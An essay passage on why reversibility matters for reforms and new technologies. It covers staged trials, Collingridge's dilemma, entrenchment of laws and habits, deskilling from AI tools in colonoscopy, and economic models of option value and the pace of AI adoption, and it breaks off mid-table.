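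Trials in a few institutions mislead in other ways. Elster's example is firms that their workers own and run. The first such firms might do unusually well because people work harder when they know they are taking part in an experiment (the Hawthorne effect). They might attract exceptionally able workers, or reckless ones. Banks might refuse them credit, while sympathisers might rescue them in hard times. They would lose money by training workers who then left for ordinary firms. If worker-owned firms were good at copying but bad at inventing, a few of them could prosper on other firms' inventions, but an economy made up only of worker-owned firms would do worse. Some of these distortions make the results look better and others make them look worse, so reformers cannot simply adjust the results up or down. They can reduce some distortions, for example by choosing the firms by lot, but a trial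 among ordinary firms cannot show how worker-owned firms would do without them.

Early effects may also come from the transition rather than from the new institutions themselves. When institutions change, people's aims and habits change too, and Elster thought a reform should be judged by how the new institutions work with the new habits. For example, a country that moves from a system good at creating resources to one good at using them might prosper for some years on what the old system had built up, then end up poorer than before. Temporary trials also distort results because people know the trials will end. Someone offered a guaranteed income for three years will probably keep their job, but might leave it if the income were for life.

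Elster concluded that small experiments are "simply too inconclusive" and that societies may need large, long ones. But long experiments can make mistakes harder to correct. The settled effects of a change appear only after people have adapted to it, and their adapting makes it harder to undo. A trial that ends sooner shows only the transition. After twenty years of worker-owned firms, for example, banks, courts, savers and a generation of managers would have arranged their affairs around them. If the country then decided that the old firms had been better, restoring them among people with new habits would be another untried change.

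Elster then asked whether citizens would agree to be "guinea pigs" in such experiments. He thought they would if they saw the reform as fundamentally just, as many people did when governments extended the vote and built the welfare state. They would then accept the difficulties as part of learning rather than as reasons to retreat. Such conviction may help people persist through a long experiment, but it also makes them less willing to admit that it has failed. That reluctance seems reasonable for the right to vote, which people value for itself, but it is dangerous for a reform justified mainly by its results.

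The conflict between learning about a change and being able to reverse it affects fewer changes than Elster's argument may suggest. Researchers can find a rare harm that appears quickly by studying many people for a short time, and they can withdraw the change before anyone has adapted to it. If a harm is common but develops slowly, they may need to follow only a few hundred people for many years, while everyone else carries on as before. They need both scale and time only when the effects depend on most of society having adapted.

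The weaknesses of small trials do not imply that people should prefer large ones. Vital City's *Incrementalism Beats YOLO* ("you only live once") defends modest reforms. It objects that there is often no evidence at all for "bold and broad" interventions, so their supporters are asking for a leap into the unknown.

### Raising the scale in stages

Reformers can also start small and expose more people in stages, and the 3/n rule makes this look very attractive. If a stage of n people shows no harm, the rate of harm is probably below 3/n. If the next stage has ten times as many people, the expected number harmed in it is therefore at most about

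10n × 3/n = 30

This holds whether the trial grows from 300 people to 3,000 or from 300,000 to 3 million. If each stage only doubles the number of people, the figure is six. The likely damage per stage stays about the same while the evidence improves.

Expanding in smaller, more cautious steps takes longer. Going from 300 people to 10 million takes five tenfold stages or about fifteen doublings. If each stage lasts a year, the doubling plan takes about fifteen years instead of five, and people who would have benefited from the change wait longer for it.

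Expanding a trial in stages does not protect people from a harm that takes longer to appear than each stage lasts. Suppose reformers widen a trial tenfold every year, starting with 300 people, and the change makes one person in ten ill after five years. The trial looks safe until the first 30 people fall ill, but by then more than 3 million have joined, and over 300,000 of them will fall ill too. Five-year stages would have revealed the harm before the trial grew, but the reformers did not know about the delay.

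Thresholds are also a problem for staged reform. Jones, in *Autonomy-supporting reforms*, compares reform to walking around a mountain, where one more step may take the walker a little further or over a cliff. If trouble begins when half the population has adopted a change, clean results at 5 and 20 per cent give little assurance that going further is safe. Smaller stages help if the trouble builds up gradually, since officials can see it coming and stop. If it arrives all at once, smaller stages only limit how far past the threshold the change goes.

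Elster's objection also applies to the last stage, because the remaining ordinary firms disappear only then and nobody has yet seen how the new firms do without them. The last stage also removes the comparison group and often the fallback. A few rules cannot be introduced in stages. Vital City's *The Precautionary Principle* gives the example of a state's minimum driving age, which is not suited to an experimental trial, although there is good evidence that driving-age restrictions reduce crime in the United States and Canada. Researchers can still compare neighbouring states that have different laws.

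### Many reforms at once

Barrett recommends making use of such differences. He argues that in a complex society predictions get worse as reforms get larger and as people look further ahead, because an error about one institution spreads to predictions about every institution it affects. People are much better at judging a change after making it than at predicting its effects. He concludes that reformers should aim to make their society better at improving itself. Its members should try many reforms, keep those that work and drop the others. They should sometimes choose a reform because they would learn more from it, even if another promises more justice immediately. Barrett rules out experiments that impose severe risks on people who have not accepted those risks, or whose costs fall systematically on disadvantaged groups.

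Separate jurisdictions can try different policies at the same time, as the states in a federation can. Common institutions spread the results and limit the harm that one jurisdiction does to another. Such a system meets several of Elster's objections. A whole state can adopt measures that work only together and keep them for decades, long enough for habits to change. Its neighbours meanwhile continue with the older arrangements, which the country can fall back on.

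Even fifty states can try only fifty combinations of features at a time, while ten features that a state can either have or lack combine in 1,024 ways. People and firms move between states, so a state's results depend partly on who arrives and who leaves. The people of a state that chose badly may also find that choice hard to reverse, even if the rest of the country has lost nothing. Barrett thinks learning requires reluctance to adopt policies that are hard to reverse, but he does not want every choice kept open, because people should be able to make successful reforms last.

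### Scale and containment

Starting with few people limits the damage only if the harm stays with them. Suppose each case of a harm causes, on average, R further cases. If R is less than one, a single case leads on average to a total of

1/(1 − R)

cases, counting itself. That is two cases if R is a half and ten if R is nine tenths. If R is one or more, the average total has no limit, and the harm may spread until it runs out of people or something stops it. The 3/n rule does not help here, because the number of people or places in the trial is no longer the number at risk.

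Jones describes how problems in one social system can spread to others. If technology becomes cheap enough to replace many workers, household incomes fall, then spending, then profits, and unemployment may also set off unrest. He writes for left-wing movements that want fast and irreversible change, but he warns that anyone who tries to push one huge change through all these systems from the centre will quickly lose control of it.

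Dividing a large change into independent parts can contain errors that start within one part, but not errors that all the parts share. Suppose 10 million people get their water from 1,000 separate waterworks of equal size, and all the waterworks adopt a new treatment on the same day. If an operator at one of them gets the dose wrong, the mistake reaches 10,000 people. If the treatment itself is harmful, or every waterworks buys the same contaminated chemical, the harm can reach all 10 million.

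Independent parts also provide better evidence. If all 1,000 waterworks run for a year without a breakdown, the yearly breakdown rate is probably below three in 1,000. If a single plant served the same 10 million people, its engineers would learn much less from a trouble-free year, because even a plant with a 50% chance of breaking down each year gets through its first year half the time.

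## Reversibility and how slow change removes it

If a new water treatment turns out to be harmful, the waterworks that adopted it have to go back to the old one. A waterworks that kept its old equipment can switch back within a day, while one that sold it for scrap may need two years and a large loan. Switching back does not cure people the water has already harmed. Reversibility is therefore usually a matter of degree, and a change can become harder to reverse even if the change itself stays the same.

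### Time, cost and residual harm

We can measure how reversible a change is by the time and money needed to undo it and the harm that remains afterward. If a town closes its tram line, for example, we can ask how long the line would take to reopen, how much that would cost, and what harm would remain.

| Time since the closure | Time to restore the trams | Cost | Residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
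| One month | One week | £100,000 | Some missed appointments |
| Five years | Two years | £30 million | Lost jobs and closed shops along the route |
| Thirty years | Ten years | £500 million | Three decades of journeys that people could not make |

The council made one decision and did not revisit it. Meanwhile, the drivers found other work, the company sold the trams, and builders put houses on the depot.

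*Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (Verbruggen, 2013) defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore how well a system performs its function. It comes in degrees, from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility at the absolute end. Verbruggen's measures, which differ slightly from those in the table, are how long the effects last, what it costs to revoke the action, and how far something else can substitute for what people lost. Substitution depends on whether people want the thing itself or only what it did. A good bus service can make up for the trams if the townspeople just want to get to work, but not if they were fond of the trams.

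The legal scholar Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, also thinks the useful question is usually what reversal would cost. He points out that every act is irreversible if described narrowly enough, since a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Permanence alone is no reason for caution, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but few people take special precautions against it.

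Sunstein distinguishes two meanings of "irreversible". Economists mean that investors cannot get their money back. A firm can close a bank account and recover the whole sum, but it cannot recover what it spent on advertising, and it can sell its used computers only at a loss. A firm that commits its money also gives up the chance to wait for better information, and the value of keeping that chance is called option value. In environmental ethics, "irreversible" refers to the loss of something unique. If a species of tiger dies out, no payment would fully compensate people, because they did not value the species in the way they value money.

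A rich or patient government can recover from a sunk cost, but extra money does little to make up for the loss of something unique. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, also counts a loss as irreparable if it can be remedied only in part, and he adds that outsiders may never know whether a remedy was enough. For example, a court that compensates a family for a lost home may never learn whether the payment made up for the loss.

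A rule of always choosing the reversible course would often be impossible to follow. Sunstein's main example is climate change. A country that delays cutting its emissions adds gases to the air, some of which stay there for centuries. A country that cuts them spends money it cannot recover on equipment, and if it replaces coal with nuclear power, it takes on other lasting risks. Some economists have concluded that uncertainty is a reason to invest less in cuts. Sunstein compares the size and likelihood of the losses on each side and thinks the losses from climate change justify the investment. That seems the right way to argue, because both courses have irreversible effects.

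### Four barriers to going back

Some barriers to reversing an error are physical. If a factory's smoke has already killed 200 people, fitting filters to its chimneys will not bring them back.

Other barriers to reversal are economic. A city that has torn out its gas pipes and moved to electric heating still knows how to lay gas pipes, but it would have to pay for them again and write off the money it spent on electric heating.

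Political barriers arise when a change creates people who would lose if it were reversed. Suppose a subsidy costs each of 10 million taxpayers £5 a year and pays £10,000 a year to each of 5,000 firms. Few taxpayers will write to their representative over £5, but every firm has a reason to. Parliament could end the subsidy in an afternoon at no expense, but may keep it for decades.

Lost knowledge can make a change hard to reverse even when everything else has survived. Suppose a navy stops teaching its officers to navigate by the stars. The sextants can sit in a cupboard for forty years without harm, but once the last officers who used them retire, nobody is left to teach new officers. Books preserve part of the skill, and the navy has to rediscover the rest by practice.

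The same change can also be harder to reverse for some people than for others. A company that leases farmland for a plantation can end the lease in a month. The farmers who left that land for the city may have sold their tools and animals, and their children may never have learned to farm.

### A slow loss that nobody could undo

Physical barriers to reversal can form gradually. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of domestic cattle, once lived across much of Europe, Asia and North Africa. Over many centuries, hunters and farmers reduced its range until the last known herd lived in a royal forest in Poland, protected by the king's gamekeepers. The gamekeepers counted 38 animals in 1564. The last aurochs, a cow, died in 1627.

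The aurochs declined so slowly that people had centuries to notice. Near the end somebody did, and counted the animals and tried to save them, but the protection came too late. In the 1920s two German zoo directors, the brothers Heinz and Lutz Heck, began crossing breeds of cattle to produce animals that resembled the aurochs. If we judge a replacement by its function, as Verbruggen allows, such cattle might make up for part of the loss, for example by keeping forest clearings open. But they are domestic cattle of a different shape, so they don't bring back the aurochs itself.

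Slow losses are easy to miss because people tend to compare each year with the one before. If a forest shrinks by 1 per cent a year, each year's loss may be smaller than the error in an inspector's survey, yet after 70 years about half the forest has gone. Popper's piecemeal engineer, checking one step at a time, would also miss the loss unless he kept a record of the starting point.

Joseph Guth, legal director of the environmental group SEHN, draws a stronger conclusion. He argues that people have always assumed they could tolerate any number of small harms as by-products of growth, and that the total is now damaging the Earth's capacity to support them. He would stop using cost-benefit analysis to justify individual harms and limit their total instead. He is right that small harms can add up to a dangerous total. But officials could cap the total and still use cost-benefit analysis to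 decide which projects deserve a share, although they would have to agree on the cap.

### How a change settles in

Entrenchment often happens without anyone intending it. When a country moves from cash to phone payments, for example, at first a shopkeeper can go back to cash any day.

A gradual shift from cash to cards first becomes harder to reverse because of investment. Shops buy card readers and new tills, and banks close branches and remove cash machines that too few people use. Going back would then mean buying the old equipment again and wasting the money spent on the new equipment.

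People's habits change next, as they stop carrying coins and come to rely on their phones for every payment. No single habit is hard to break, but millions of people would have to break theirs at about the same time, because cash works only if customers carry it and shops accept it.

Then the skills needed to handle cash disappear. Cashiers forget how to spot a forged note, and the firms that moved money between banks dismiss their drivers and planners. Cash is still legal, and people think of it as the fallback, but after ten years it may no longer work as one if the phone network fails for a week.

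Interest groups form around the new arrangement. Payment companies earn a fee on each cashless sale and employ people to defend it, while the makers of safes and cash machines are now too few to oppose them. The payment companies can succeed without a conspiracy because they only have to care more about the outcome than everyone else does.

The law usually changes last. The tax office requires electronic receipts, and parliament lets shops refuse cash. By then, a minister who wants to bring cash back needs new legislation, new equipment, trained staff and a public willing to change its habits again.

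The order varies, and some changes begin with a law. What matters for the correction loop is how fast the cost of undoing rises compared with how soon people learn that something is wrong. Suppose undoing a change costs C at first, the cost rises by a fraction g every year, and ending the harm would be worth B. Going back stops being worthwhile after

ln(B/C) / ln(1 + g)

years. With C at £10 million, B at £100 million and the cost rising by 15 per cent a year, the government has about 16 years. A harm that comes to light after ten years would cost about £40 million to undo, which is still worth paying. If the cost rises by 30 per cent a year, the government has less than nine years, and the same discovery comes too late.

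Slowing a change down can make it harder to undo. Suppose the harm from a new system becomes visible only when a million people use it. A quick roll-out reaches a million users in three years and a slow one in twelve. If the cost of undoing the change starts at £10 million and rises by 15 per cent a year, it will be about £15 million when the harm becomes visible in the quick roll-out and about £54 million in the slow one, where many users will have had a decade to adapt to the system. A slow roll-out still has an advantage when each person falls ill some years after first exposure, because fewer people will have joined by then. Reformers who slow a change down should therefore ask what will happen during the extra years, and whether anyone will be looking for harm.

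### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem for new technologies in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the economy and daily life depend on it so much that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is the car. Early in the twentieth century, a British royal commission considered the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads to be their most serious problem. Road builders dealt with the dust, but by the time people understood what cars would do to the air and to the layout of towns, millions of people depended on driving.

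Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, because he did not expect better forecasting to solve the dilemma. His advice is close to Popper's, but it applies to the choice of technology as well as to the size of the steps. A council that cannot predict whether a new heating system will work well can still ask how much it would cost to remove.

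The history of leaded petrol counts against a strict reading of the dilemma. Doctors warned of lead poisoning in the 1920s, when companies had only just begun to sell the fuel, so people had some of the knowledge while change was still easy, but they lacked the power to prevail over the companies. Governments did eventually remove the fuel, even though nearly every car in the world had once run on it, because refiners had substitutes and drivers could keep their roads and most of their habits. But Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped only in 2021, almost a century after the first sales, and nobody could undo the poisoning of the children who had breathed the fumes. The dilemma describes a common tendency, which is weaker when there are good substitutes.

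In *The Management of Scale* (1992), Collingridge argued that some technologies are inflexible from the start because they come in large units, take a long time to build, need a lot of capital and depend on special infrastructure. A long lead time delays the evidence about a technology without delaying the commitment to it, so building slowly can be less cautious than it looks. If an electricity company orders one power station a year and each takes ten years to build, it will have ordered ten before the first produces any electricity. A fault that shows only in operation will then be in all ten. If a smaller type takes one year to build, the company can run the first before it orders the second.

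A long project is more flexible if its stages produce usable results, as the flights before the first Moon landing did. Projects that have no use when half-built are the hardest to stop. A half-finished dam holds back no water, so at every review its managers can truthfully say that a little more money will produce the whole benefit and that stopping will produce none.

### How long laws last

A legislature can repeal what it passed, so law would seem to be the easiest of these barriers to remove. To test how often repeal happens, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected the histories of more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided in close referendums since 1900. He looked at votes within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent. A proposal with 50.5 per cent support is much like one with 49.5 per cent, so which of the two becomes law is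 close to chance. If the proposals that passed and those that failed differ decades later, the vote is the likely cause. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

Passing a referendum raised the chance that the policy was in force 20, 40 and even 100 years later by over 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that had narrowly failed. The gap narrowed mostly in the first few decades, when voters or legislators adopted many of the failed proposals, and very slowly after that.

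A policy that lasts may be a good one. But if voters and legislators regularly reviewed old decisions on their merits, the result of one narrow vote would eventually stop mattering, because good proposals would pass and bad ones would disappear. Freitas-Groff concludes that many policies are in force, or not, for reasons unrelated to what the electorate now wants. Inertia also preserves mistakes of omission, because a good proposal that lost by a few hundred votes may not pass for a century.

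His explanation partly contradicts the usual account of entrenchment, because he found no evidence that people changed their minds once a policy was in place or that policies built up their own support. Loss of attention fitted the data best. A referendum briefly makes an issue prominent, then people stop thinking about it and nobody proposes a repeal. Policies that had received more news coverage beforehand, or that directly affected more people, lasted less well. Judgements of a policy's importance and forecasts of its effect on state finances made no difference to how long it lasted. He found similar patterns in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums abroad, though with signs that taxes and other matters open to bargaining persisted less, since a weaker version often passed later.

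This suggests that for many laws, the missing step in correcting errors is the decision to look again. That is hopeful, because putting an old law back on the agenda is easier than rebuilding a tram line. This inference applies less well where people have invested heavily. Freitas-Groff measured whether the law was still in force, not what repeal would have cost.

### Skills that people stop using

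Lost skills are harder to detect than lost equipment, since a person who no longer practises may feel as competent as ever. Some of the best evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres in a trial began to use AI software that marks suspected growths on the screen, with the software on or off depending on the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared how well the doctors did without the software in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after.

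Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards, working without it, they did so in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The fall of six percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. After allowing for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower.

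The study's design leaves other explanations open. Poland suspended its screening programme at the start of 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, as often happens after an unusually good period. The number of advanced adenomas per patient hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths, though these numbers are small. Nobody tested whether the doctors recovered after the software was withdrawn for good. Replying to letters about the study, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), Budzyń and two co-authors said it raised hypotheses that now need proper trials.

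Van de Sande and colleagues accept that unaided detection fell but interpret the fall as skill reallocation. When a tool reliably does part of a task, people practise that part less and give their attention to something else, such as examining the whole surface of the bowel. The researchers think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is missing or wrong. They suggest that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the software off.

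Given the Polish figures, it is unclear how much practice would be enough. After the software arrived, the doctors still did 648 of 1,382 procedures (47 per cent) without it. If the decline was real, working unaided almost half the time did not prevent it within three months. The proposal may still work, because deliberate practice with feedback is different from ordinary work.

Hospitals also have good reason to keep the software. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in the American health service for veterans. It compared 269 doctors at 42 facilities that had a detection device with 547 doctors at 97 control facilities, and the device raised detection whatever the doctor's skill. Budzyń and colleagues had suggested that earlier trials might exaggerate the benefit of AI because doctors in the comparison group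 had come to depend on it. Such exaggeration seems less likely in this study, because the comparison doctors worked at separate facilities. People come to rely on a useful tool faster than on a useless one, because nobody wants to switch it off to keep up a skill.

No study has followed workers long enough to show what happens to unused skills over decades, so researchers have turned to models. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, describe human skill by a number H between 0 and 1 and the share of tasks that people hand to AI by D. Skill changes at the rate

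α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term represents learning, at a speed set by α. It shrinks as people hand over more tasks and when they have little skill to build on. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets beginners start from nothing. The second term represents forgetting, at a speed set by β. In another equation, people hand over more tasks the further AI surpasses them and the more others do the same.

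Recovery is slower than loss in this model when skill has fallen low, because people learn by using skills they already have. If they give up AI completely, those with half their skill relearn about 25 times as fast as those with none. Park and colleagues' equation supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. Relearning speeds up as it proceeds, so without AI it takes only about four times as long to go from no skill to one half as from one quarter to one half. In their own simulations, reducing ε from 0.25 to 0.01 lengthened recovery from 28 to about 78 units of time, less than threefold. Whether that means years or centuries depends on the learning speed, which they estimated only from school mathematics scores in 15 countries, and many things besides technology affect those scores.

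Simulations of 100 people showed a sharp threshold in AI performance. Average skill stayed above 0.8 when AI performed at less than about 80 per cent of the human level, but fell to 0.16 when AI performed at 90 per cent. Park and colleagues then required the simulated people to do some tasks without AI. Reserving 20 per cent of tasks in this way raised skill from 0.159 to 0.305. They correctly describe this as preserving 92 per cent more capability, but 0.305 is less than a third of full skill and below the 0.5 that they chose as the mark of resilience. Skill passed that mark only when 40 per cent of tasks were reserved, reaching 0.528.

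These numbers are not a guide to how many AI-free days a hospital needs. The colonoscopy study supplied one of the model's four rates of forgetting, but one measurement before and one after are not enough to show whether skill declines smoothly or collapses at a threshold. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis. The more reliable lesson is that, if people need some skill to relearn the rest, as the model assumes, an organisation should test its fallback while it still has people who know how to use it.

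### Losing the means of correction

People can still complain, vote and try again after a bad tax, a neglected skill or a closed tram line. Changes to elections, courts and a free press can be harder to reverse, because citizens use these institutions to correct other mistakes. The press helps them notice mistakes, elections let them replace leaders who refuse to change course, and courts can make a government obey legal limits.

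Popper considered the extreme case in which a majority votes for a tyrant. He thought that democrats who accept majority decisions need not regard them as right, and should keep defending the institutions that let people dismiss their rulers. He believed violence was justified only under a tyranny that made peaceful reform impossible, and only to make such reform possible. The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), judges political institutions by how well they help people remove bad rulers and bad policies without violence. He also raises the possibility that all moral duties rest on the duty not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes.

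Germany in 1933 is the standard example. On 23 March its parliament passed the Enabling Act, which allowed Hitler's cabinet to make laws without parliament. The Act was due to expire after four years, but by then the Nazi party had approved every member of parliament, and they renewed it. The loss was not permanent. West Germans voted in free national elections again in 1949 and East Germans in 1990, but only after a world war that killed tens of millions and, in the east, four more decades without them.

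Reversibility can also disappear gradually. A government may appoint loyal judges as the old ones retire, give state advertising only to friendly newspapers, and redraw voting districts in its own favour. The next government could undo any one of these measures, but together they reduce the chance that a different government will take office. They also weaken the newspapers and judges who would have warned people about the danger. Human influence could fade in a similar way if people handed ever more decisions to AI systems.

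An essay on the website E-IR recommends reversibility as a principle for politics, meaning that policies should stay easy to change because unintended consequences are unavoidable. This is good advice for ordinary policies, but election rules would protect nobody if every government could rewrite them as easily as a tax rate. Policies stay correctable partly because the rules for correcting them are harder to change.

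Courts and voting systems have faults, and a ban on changing them would make those faults permanent. Deutsch's principle does not require a ban. Before agreeing to a change, people can ask whether its opponents could reverse it by ordinary means if they won the next election. Longer opening hours at polling stations pass this test, but a power to postpone the election fails it, even if the government promises to use the power only once.

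## Economic models that vary reversibility

Reversible changes usually differ from irreversible ones in other ways too, so it is hard to observe the value of reversibility on its own. Economists can isolate it by modelling a decision and varying only how reversible it is. The results depend on the assumptions and numbers they choose, so the models are better at explaining why reversibility matters than at measuring how much.

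### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that ordinary cost-benefit estimates leave out the option value people lose when they make an irreversible choice. People lose this value even if they are indifferent to risk.

Suppose a city can replace the salt on its winter roads with a new chemical, which would save £1 million a winter. There is a 20 per cent chance that the chemical corrodes bridges, in which case it would do £4 million of damage each winter. The city's planners look two winters ahead and value £1 next winter at 90p now. Before the second winter, a laboratory will find out whether the chemical is corrosive.

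If the city keeps its salt lorries, it can go back to salt. Starting at once gains an average of £0.2 million in the first winter, which is the £1 million saving minus a 20 per cent chance of £4 million in damage. The city carries on in the second winter only if the chemical is harmless. That 80 per cent chance of saving another £1 million is worth £0.72 million now, which brings the total to £0.92 million. Waiting a year gives only £0.72 million.

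If the city must sell its lorries to pay for the switch, it cannot switch back. In that case, starting at once gains £0.2 million in the first winter and another £0.2 million in the second, which is worth £0.18 million now.

| | Start at once | Wait for the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| The city can go back | £0.92 million | £0.72 million |
| The city cannot go back | £0.38 million | £0.72 million |

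The city should switch at once if it can switch back, and wait if it cannot. The expected gain from switching at once is £0.92 million if the switch is reversible and £0.38 million if it is not. The difference, £0.54 million, is the option value. It equals the 20 per cent chance of corrosion multiplied by the £3 million net loss in the second winter, discounted by a tenth. An official who only checked whether expected savings exceed expected damage would find a surplus of £0.38 million and approve an irreversible switch, leaving the city £0.34 million worse off than if it had waited.

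Waiting is worthwhile only if people will learn something they can use. If the laboratory had an even chance of detecting corrosion, the option value would halve to £0.27 million. If the city also had an even chance of getting its lorries back, the option value would halve again, to about £0.14 million. That is less than the £0.2 million the city gains in the first winter, so the city should start at once.

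### A technology that may turn out badly

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, extended this reasoning to a technology that could spread through a whole economy, with generative AI in mind. In their model, each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new one may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks, which they call a "disaster". Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it happens at a random time, so each year without one makes people more confident that none will come.

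After a disaster, every sector still using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, because a more capable technology does more harm when misused. Only some sectors can switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that secondary schools, for example, may be unable to stop using AI even if it clearly harms learning.

Their planner should move a sector to the new technology when

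αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output that the sector gains now. Q_N and Q_O are the qualities of the new and old technologies, and α is how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss from a disaster, where μ is the current belief that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it arrives if it is coming, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The square brackets contain what a stuck sector loses for ever, which is the output it would have had from the old technology and the amount by which the damage, δ, exceeds the new technology's output. The growth rates of the two technologies are g_O and g_N, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future.

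If η is zero, the right side is zero. The planner should then adopt the new technology as soon as it produces more than the old one, regardless of how likely a disaster is, how much damage it would do or how fast the technology improves. The new technology's growth rate appears only inside the brackets, so faster growth alone is no reason to delay.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that η lies strictly between zero and one, so zero is a limiting case. The growth rate matters again once η is above zero. As g_N approaches ρ, the loss inside the brackets grows without limit, and even a small chance of getting stuck can justify a long delay.

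This explains their most surprising result, that people should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if its potential damage is large. The damage in a stuck sector is greater if the technology keeps getting more powerful. Delay also sacrifices relatively little, because most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

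### How much the chance of getting stuck matters

To illustrate the model, Acemoglu and Lensman put the initial chance of a disaster at 20 per cent and its average arrival time at 20 years. Damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and η is 0.5, so half the sectors cannot switch back to the old technology. The old technology grows at 2 per cent a year, and people discount the future at 4 per cent. With these values, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 per cent.

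The effect of reversibility becomes clear if we keep these numbers and change only η. When α and η are the same in every sector, the condition for switching gives a damage threshold

L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)]

where q is the natural logarithm of Q_N/Q_O. Sectors with damages below L should switch. In the 2.6 per cent case, after ten quiet years the chance of a disaster has fallen to about 13 per cent and the new technology is about 6 per cent better than the old one. With η at 0.5, L is about 0.59. Since the lowest damage is 1, no sector should have switched. With η at 0.05, L is about 2.82. Damages are spread evenly from 1 to 5, so about 45 per cent of sectors should have switched.

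| Growth of the new technology | Chance of getting stuck | First sector switches | Share switched after 10 years | Last sector switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 per cent | 0.5 | Year 18 | None | Year 43 |
| 2.6 per cent | 0.05 | Year 4 | 45 per cent | Year 15 |
| 3.8 per cent | 0.5 | Year 9 | Under 1 per cent | Year 59 |
| 3.8 per cent | 0.05 | Year 1 | 23 per cent | Year 24 |

In both cases, cutting the chance of getting stuck to a tenth shortens the time to full adoption by more than half. Faster growth makes the first sectors switch sooner, because the new technology pulls ahead sooner, but it makes the most dangerous sectors switch later.

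Private firms would move faster than this planner because they bear only part of the damage. Sectors might also switch in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out, for example, that AI-made disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. The tax they derive to keep each sector from switching too early is also proportional to η, so it is zero if every sector can switch back.

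That last result relies on Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that a disaster hurts firms enough to make them drop the new technology wherever they can. They note that firms would otherwise keep using it even in sectors where switching back was possible. For example, a social media company that profits from disinformation could remove the software in a day but might not want to. Applying the model therefore requires counting such firms as unable to switch back, which makes η larger than an estimate based only on technical feasibility.

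Acemoglu and Lensman call their work a first attempt and say that the true values of their parameters are hugely uncertain. The figure of 43 years therefore means little as a forecast. Comparing the rows is more useful because the uncertain parameters are the same in each, though other values would change the size of the gap.

### Learning by use and learning in the laboratory

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the timing of a disaster does not depend on how many sectors have switched to the new technology, so people learn about it by waiting. Acemoglu and Lensman consider this assumption reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. But some harms may appear only when many people use it. Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) compares "lab learning", which does not depend on adoption,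 with learning by doing, which does. *Economic Policy* published a version of the paper in 2025.

The city with the road chemical can illustrate his comparison. Suppose no laboratory can test the chemical, and the city chooses what share x of its roads to treat in the first winter. If the chemical is corrosive, engineers notice with probability x, so they are certain to notice if the city treats every road and have an even chance if it treats half.

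If the city can go back, its expected gain over the two winters, in millions of pounds, is

0.18 + 0.74x

Treating more roads saves more money and also provides more information, so the city should treat all of them and expect to gain £0.92 million. If it cannot go back, treated roads must stay on the chemical even after engineers find corrosion, and the expected gain is

0.18 + 0.74x − 0.54x²

The extra term is the cost of being stuck. It rises with the square of x because treating more roads makes it both more likely that engineers find corrosion and more expensive when they do. The gain is greatest, at about £0.43 million, when the city treats about 69 per cent of its roads. For a benefit b, a damage d, a chance of harm p and a discount factor β, the best share is

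1/2 + (b − pd)/(2βp(d − b))

whenever that falls between zero and one and beats not starting at all. The formula printed in Gans's January 2024 draft gives 94 per cent for these numbers, but it does not follow from the draft's own statement of what the planner is maximising, which gives 69 per cent. The draft also has a wrong sign in the cutoff for reversible adoption. With the city's numbers, a reversible trial on all the roads stops being worthwhile when the chance of harm passes about 39 per cent, whereas the printed cutoff is about 61 per cent. These slips change the numbers but not his main comparison.

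The table gives the best first-winter share for different chances of harm, calculated from Gans's objective. The laboratory columns assume that the laboratory always detects a corrosive chemical before the second winter.

| Chance of harm | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Laboratory, reversible | Laboratory, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
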